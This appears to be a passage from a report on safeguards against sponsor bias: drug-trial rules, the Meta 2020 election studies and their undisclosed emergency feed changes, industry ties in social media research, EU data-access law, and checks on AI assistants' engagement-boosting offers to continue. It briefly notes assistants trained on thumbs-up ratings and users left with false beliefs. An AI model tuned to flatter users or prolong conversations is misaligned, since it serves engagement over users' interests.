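From 2005, *JAMA* required an academic statistician to independently analyse industry-sponsored trials that only company employees had analysed. Elizabeth Wager and colleagues (2010) found that *JAMA* then published fewer industry-funded trials, while *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* did not. Companies may have sent their trials to journals with easier terms, which would have moved the problem without reducing it. *JAMA* dropped the rule in 2013. It is unknown whether the extra analyses made the published results more accurate.

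Many trials also have a data monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. These boards exist mainly to protect patients, and one recommended halting the 1989 trial that exposed the deadly heart drugs. But a board usually has no say over the choice of comparator or what the company publishes. Decker and Ottaviani found no significant difference in signs of selective reporting between trials with and without a board. They also found none between trials whose lead researcher worked for the sponsor and trials whose lead researcher didn't.

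Stopping a trial early can also leave questions unanswered. One of the two successful later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study tested a treatment to prevent repeat blood clots and ended early because the treatment was working. That spared patients in the comparison group more time without the treatment, but it left open whether the treatment also saved lives.

### Ranking by strength of evidence

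The list below ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that each makes results less biased. A safeguard low on the list may still work.

1. **Registration, combined with posting results.** Several research teams using different methods found less selective reporting, and one found a smaller funding effect. None of them could assign registration at random.
2. **Independent analysis of the complete data.** It has overturned important conclusions, but mostly in cases that people already doubted.
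3. **Joint funding under independent control.** The Health Effects Institute has a good record over more than four decades, but it is a single institution with no comparison group.
4. **Disclosure.** It has the best experiments of all, and they show that it can backfire. The case for it is strongest where people can avoid the conflict.
5. **Monitoring boards.** They protect patients, but there is no good evidence that they reduce bias towards the sponsor.

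## Which safeguards carry over to companies that study their users

Drug companies have to list their trials in public registers, and a regulator sees the ones that fail, but a technology company can test a feature on millions of its users without telling anyone outside the company. The fullest attempt so far to put outside checks on such research was the Facebook and Instagram studies around the 2020 US presidential election, which included the experiment on how leaving Facebook affects people's emotional state.

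### The 2020 election studies

Facebook (2020) set out the terms that August. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, a programme through which Facebook shared data with researchers. Facebook funded the research but did not pay the academics. It could not block publication, though it could remove confidential or personal information from a paper. The team agreed to write down its hypotheses and analysis plans before the studies began, keep them under embargo, and publish them with the results.

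Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. After more than 500 hours of meetings, Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained to Hendrix (2023) that the academics controlled the design of the studies and the wording of the papers, but Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also let them test existing alternatives to the feed, such as showing the newest posts first, but did not let them invent new ones that might have reduced polarisation.

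The academics' decision to take no money limited what they could see. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. This team declined, so it relied on Meta employees to run the analyses on the raw user data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* notes. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen.

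The academics also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the academics could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had been holding back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

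Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments before the other papers, and they told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to show large effects. Experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so the advice was reasonable, but it also suited the company. Many headlines about the first four papers suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

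Some of the protections worked. When the two sides disagreed about methods, the academics decided. Meta staff outside the research team were not supposed to learn the results until a few weeks before publication, which left executives little chance to interfere with an unwelcome paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that everyone on the outside team had previously worked with Meta through Social Science One. But some of them were also long-standing critics of the company, so they were not a friendly panel.

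### The 63 emergency measures

In one of the experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's normal feed, ranked by its algorithm, with one that showed the newest posts first. The normal feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

But Meta changed the normal feed during the experiment, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory content. Using separate Facebook data on more than a thousand news outlets, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

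A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Set the share of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed at 100, so that it was 59.1 in the normal feed. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from election day onwards. If the measures cut the normal feed's share by 24% on those 51 days and didn't affect the other feed, the share without them would have been

59.1 / (1 − 0.24 × 51/91) ≈ 68

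On these assumptions, the algorithm still reduced untrustworthy content, but the gap between the feeds would have been about 32% instead of the 41% the paper reported. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Registering the study in advance didn't prevent this problem. The plan committed the researchers to an analysis, but Meta didn't publicly record changes to its algorithm. Guess and colleagues warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report these changes.

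Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, said no correction was warranted but published an editorial to tell readers about the concerns. Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), responded to other critics in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They reject the charge that they let industry partners control how the studies coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that the academics relied on Meta's own systems to classify content, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

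Meta may well have told the academics about the measures, but readers of the papers didn't know. Meta had an election crisis to deal with, so there is no need to suppose that it adopted the measures to look good in a study. But if a company did change its product for that reason, outsiders would struggle to find out. A committee of the US House of Representatives received the full list of measures and their dates, but Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports that the list isn't public and that a leaked memo describes only 12 of the 63.

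### Ties that readers can't see

Researchers who seem independent of the companies often have ties to them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or published with their employees. They counted only ties from the previous three to five years, the period covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

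About 49% of the articles had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% mentioned one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Academic editors handled 167 of the articles. In 35% of these, the editor had a recent tie, and the published article never disclosed it.

The definition of a tie is broad, so 49% is not the share of research that the companies paid for. The most common tie was having published with a company's employees, and a tie to any of the four companies counted even if the article was about a different one. The definition therefore covers both a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher and one whose laboratory depends on Meta. But the count also misses a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company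 had funded an editor.

Industry ties were more common than expected in articles on how people share misinformation and less common than expected in articles on how the platforms work. That fits the idea of industrial distraction, in which companies shift attention from their products to their users. However, ties were about as common as expected in articles on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose.

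Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared topics, not findings, so their work doesn't show that the articles with ties reached biased results. They also can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists studied or supported scientists who were already studying those topics. They withheld their data, which would identify individuals, so other researchers would have to rebuild the list to check it.

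### When the company has already seen the answer

In a 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a technology company can preregister a study after it has already looked at the data. Because it collects data constantly, it can analyse them in private before deciding whether to invite academics and register a plan. It can do the same with a registered report, for which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results.

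How much harm this does depends on what the company learned from its first look. Suppose it tried the offers to continue in ten countries and, by luck, they did well in one. If it registers a new test in that country, the test will probably expose the mistake, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. If it registers an analysis of its existing data instead, the favourable result is certain. But if the company noticed that the offers do well in two-week tests and badly in three-month ones, a new two-week test will usually come out well, however carefully the company registers it.

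A company can also limit what researchers can find by choosing which data to share. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta is giving four laboratories data on its teenage users. The laboratories aren't allowed to request the content those teenagers saw, so even an exemplary plan wouldn't let them discover harm from particular kinds of content.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want companies and academics to stop working together, because some research would then be impossible. Wagner thinks the academics could not have written many of the election papers without Meta. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments Are the Best Kind of Transparency* makes the general case that data alone are little help in working out cause and effect, so outsiders need to run experiments on the platforms. *It's the Algorithm*, which compares ways of reducing misinformation, also calls for studies designed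 jointly with the companies. These are strong arguments for giving outsiders access, but not for letting the company choose who gets it.

### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data even if a company doesn't want to share them. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Researchers can ask the company for data that are already public on its service. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which for most of these companies is Ireland's. They have to be free of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, children or mental wellbeing.

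*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detailed rules for internal data date from July 2025 and that regulators expected to make their first decisions in late February 2026. By mid-September regulators had not approved any requests, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Earlier that month, however, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI summaries. Both accounts could be right if AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet received any data.

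Researchers had asked for Article 40 to cover the results of companies' A/B tests, the records that matter most for judging claims about what users want. It isn't clear that they will get these results. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and that companies take the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds before they can request it.

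Even a successful request doesn't guarantee good data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that academics waited almost two years for an earlier Facebook dataset. Several papers had used it before the academics learned that it lacked nearly half the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but the academics had nothing to check the data against.

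The Commission can put pressure on companies that resist. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to give researchers access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Article 40 is only beginning to apply to AI assistants. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, with obligations that apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that this designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the designation also covers ordinary chat, though they think chat might qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Researchers might therefore be able to study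 an offer to continue when ChatGPT has searched the web but not when it has answered without searching, although the offers would look much the same to users.

An assistant with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU falls outside these rules. A researcher would also have to link the offers to a systemic risk, perhaps by arguing that they encourage compulsive use among teenagers. If the offers only waste people's time, Article 40 probably doesn't apply.

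### Recording the endpoint before the test

In the invented example, the company tested its offers to continue for two weeks and then made them standard. Before the test, it could have written a dated record of which outcome would decide the test, how long the test would run, what the offers would be compared with, and what result would make the company drop them. The record would reveal whether the team had planned to judge the offers by whether people finished their tasks, then switched to counting messages when fewer people finished.

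The record should also specify one standard of proof for favorable and unfavorable results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from the election studies, in which leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 when the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes, so they treated the result as not significant. The adjustment was sound practice, but the adjusted result would still have counted as a finding under the threshold of 0.1 that Meta had used in its study of benefits to wellbeing.

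If the team had always meant to count messages, the record would have no faults, but the conclusion would be just as weak. The example of the 63 measures shows that the record also needs to list any changes to the assistant during the test. If the company had shortened all the assistant's answers halfway through, for instance, users might have accepted the offers only because the answers had become incomplete.

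This safeguard takes the least effort. Writing the record might take an hour, and it need not contain any information about individual users. The company can protect its plans by giving the record to an outsider and publishing it later, as the election team did. AI companies have accepted preregistration in at least one joint project, the MIT experiment on ChatGPT and loneliness. Preregistering a published study is easier than doing so for every launch, where an awkward result could delay a product.

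### Counting every test

A count of all tests would show when a company had tried eight versions of the offer and announced only the one that worked. The count should be easier to produce than a register of drug trials, because the software that assigns users to different versions can log each test automatically.

The total alone would mean little. Suppose a company reports that 1,900 of its 2,000 tests in a year were successful. If most of them concerned fonts and loading times, readers learn nothing about the offers. The company would inform them far better by reporting that eleven tests concerned the offers, four of those lasted longer than a month, and three of those four had results unfavorable to the offers.

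The log would leave out interviews, surveys and analyses of old data unless someone added them by hand. It would also omit studies that the company never ran. The Tobacco Institute avoided awkward questions, and having to report every test would give a company one more reason to do the same. Requiring certain tests, such as a three-month test of any feature meant to lengthen conversations, is a partial remedy.

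Companies would object most strongly to the loss of secrecy, because a list of tests would reveal their plans to competitors. Publishing the counts by subject, six months late, would remove much of that problem without exposing any user's data or slowing a launch.

### Asking about regret three months later

The company could check whether people still appreciate the offers long after the two-week test. It could launch the feature but withhold it from a small random group for three months, then ask people in both groups whether the assistant wastes their time.

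The number of people required is small by the standards of a large company. Suppose 10% of users without the offers would say yes, and 13% of users with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs the following number of answers from each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If one person in twenty replies, the company has to contact roughly 35,000 people in each group.

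The company could then let everyone try the other version for two weeks and choose which one to keep. Their choice would be better evidence than the survey because they would have used both versions.

Such a survey would miss people who had already quit, unless the company also wrote to them. It would also miss harm that users don't notice, such as the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study. If the company began to train its assistant on the survey answers, the answers would become a less reliable test, as the thumbs-up ratings did at OpenAI.

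The delay is less of a problem than it seems, since most users can have the feature in the meantime. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the company has to keep records for months of which group each user was in and what they answered, though it doesn't have to read anyone's conversations. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction is a step towards this safeguard, but users may be satisfied without ever having tried the alternative.

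### Analysts outside the product team

The company's conclusion that users "prefer" the offers goes further than its data, and analysts with no stake in the launch would be more likely to notice. They could work for the same company but report to someone who isn't responsible for growth.

The analysts could also work blind. The company would label the two versions A and B and remove the message counts, because the counts would reveal which version had the offers. The analysts would base their conclusion on task completion, ratings and later regret. They would write it before learning which version earned more, like the advisers in Gneezy's experiment who heard about their commission last. The product team would not see the results until the analysts had finished, much as Meta's executives had to wait for the election papers.

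Blinding analysts doesn't give them data that nobody collected. If the product team never recorded whether people finished their tasks, the analysts would have only the ratings. They might also have the same problem as the election academics, who got truthful answers but only to the questions they knew to ask. They therefore need the right to search the company's data themselves and to order new measurements. They also still depend on an employer that can cut their budget or promote the people whose findings it likes.

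The main drawbacks are the analysts' salaries and a few days' delay. The data stay inside the company, so there is no new risk to secrecy or privacy. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell whether the analysts are as independent as the company claims.

Anthropic gave up more control in its agreement with three outside groups, but those groups studied how people use Claude and did not decide whether a new feature had passed its test.

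### Letting outsiders repeat the test

An outside team might choose a better endpoint, or add the version the company left out, in which the assistant offers to continue only when useful work remains. It can therefore catch design flaws that the company's own analysts have inherited.

Assistants are easier than social networks to study without the company's permission. An offer to continue is a sentence or two at the end of a reply, so researchers can build a chat page on a commercially available model, instruct the model to add the offers for a randomly chosen half of their volunteers, and follow both groups for months. Salvi and colleagues tested a shopping assistant on volunteers in a similar way. Facebook's feed is much harder to imitate because it depends on what each person's friends have posted. Even so, CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) discusses a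 study that changed the order of people's feeds without relying on the platform's permission.

An experiment of this kind doesn't require the company to reveal confidential information, and the participants can consent to sharing their data. But volunteers on an unfamiliar chat page may not behave as they do with an assistant that they use every day and that remembers them. The company may also have changed its model by the time the results come out. The outsiders would learn something about offers to continue in general, but not whether the company's own test was right.

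To check that, they would need the company's data, and conversations with an assistant can be far more private than a list of liked posts. The company could run the outsiders' code on its own machines and return only the totals. In a similar arrangement that some platforms suggested to Pierri and colleagues, researchers would propose the hypotheses and the company would test them. Running the code in-house protects users well, but it is again independence by permission, because the outsiders have to trust that the company ran the right code on complete data. An auditor with access to the machines could check that it did. The Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of the services it designates as very large, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that duty to cover ChatGPT's search function from January 2027.
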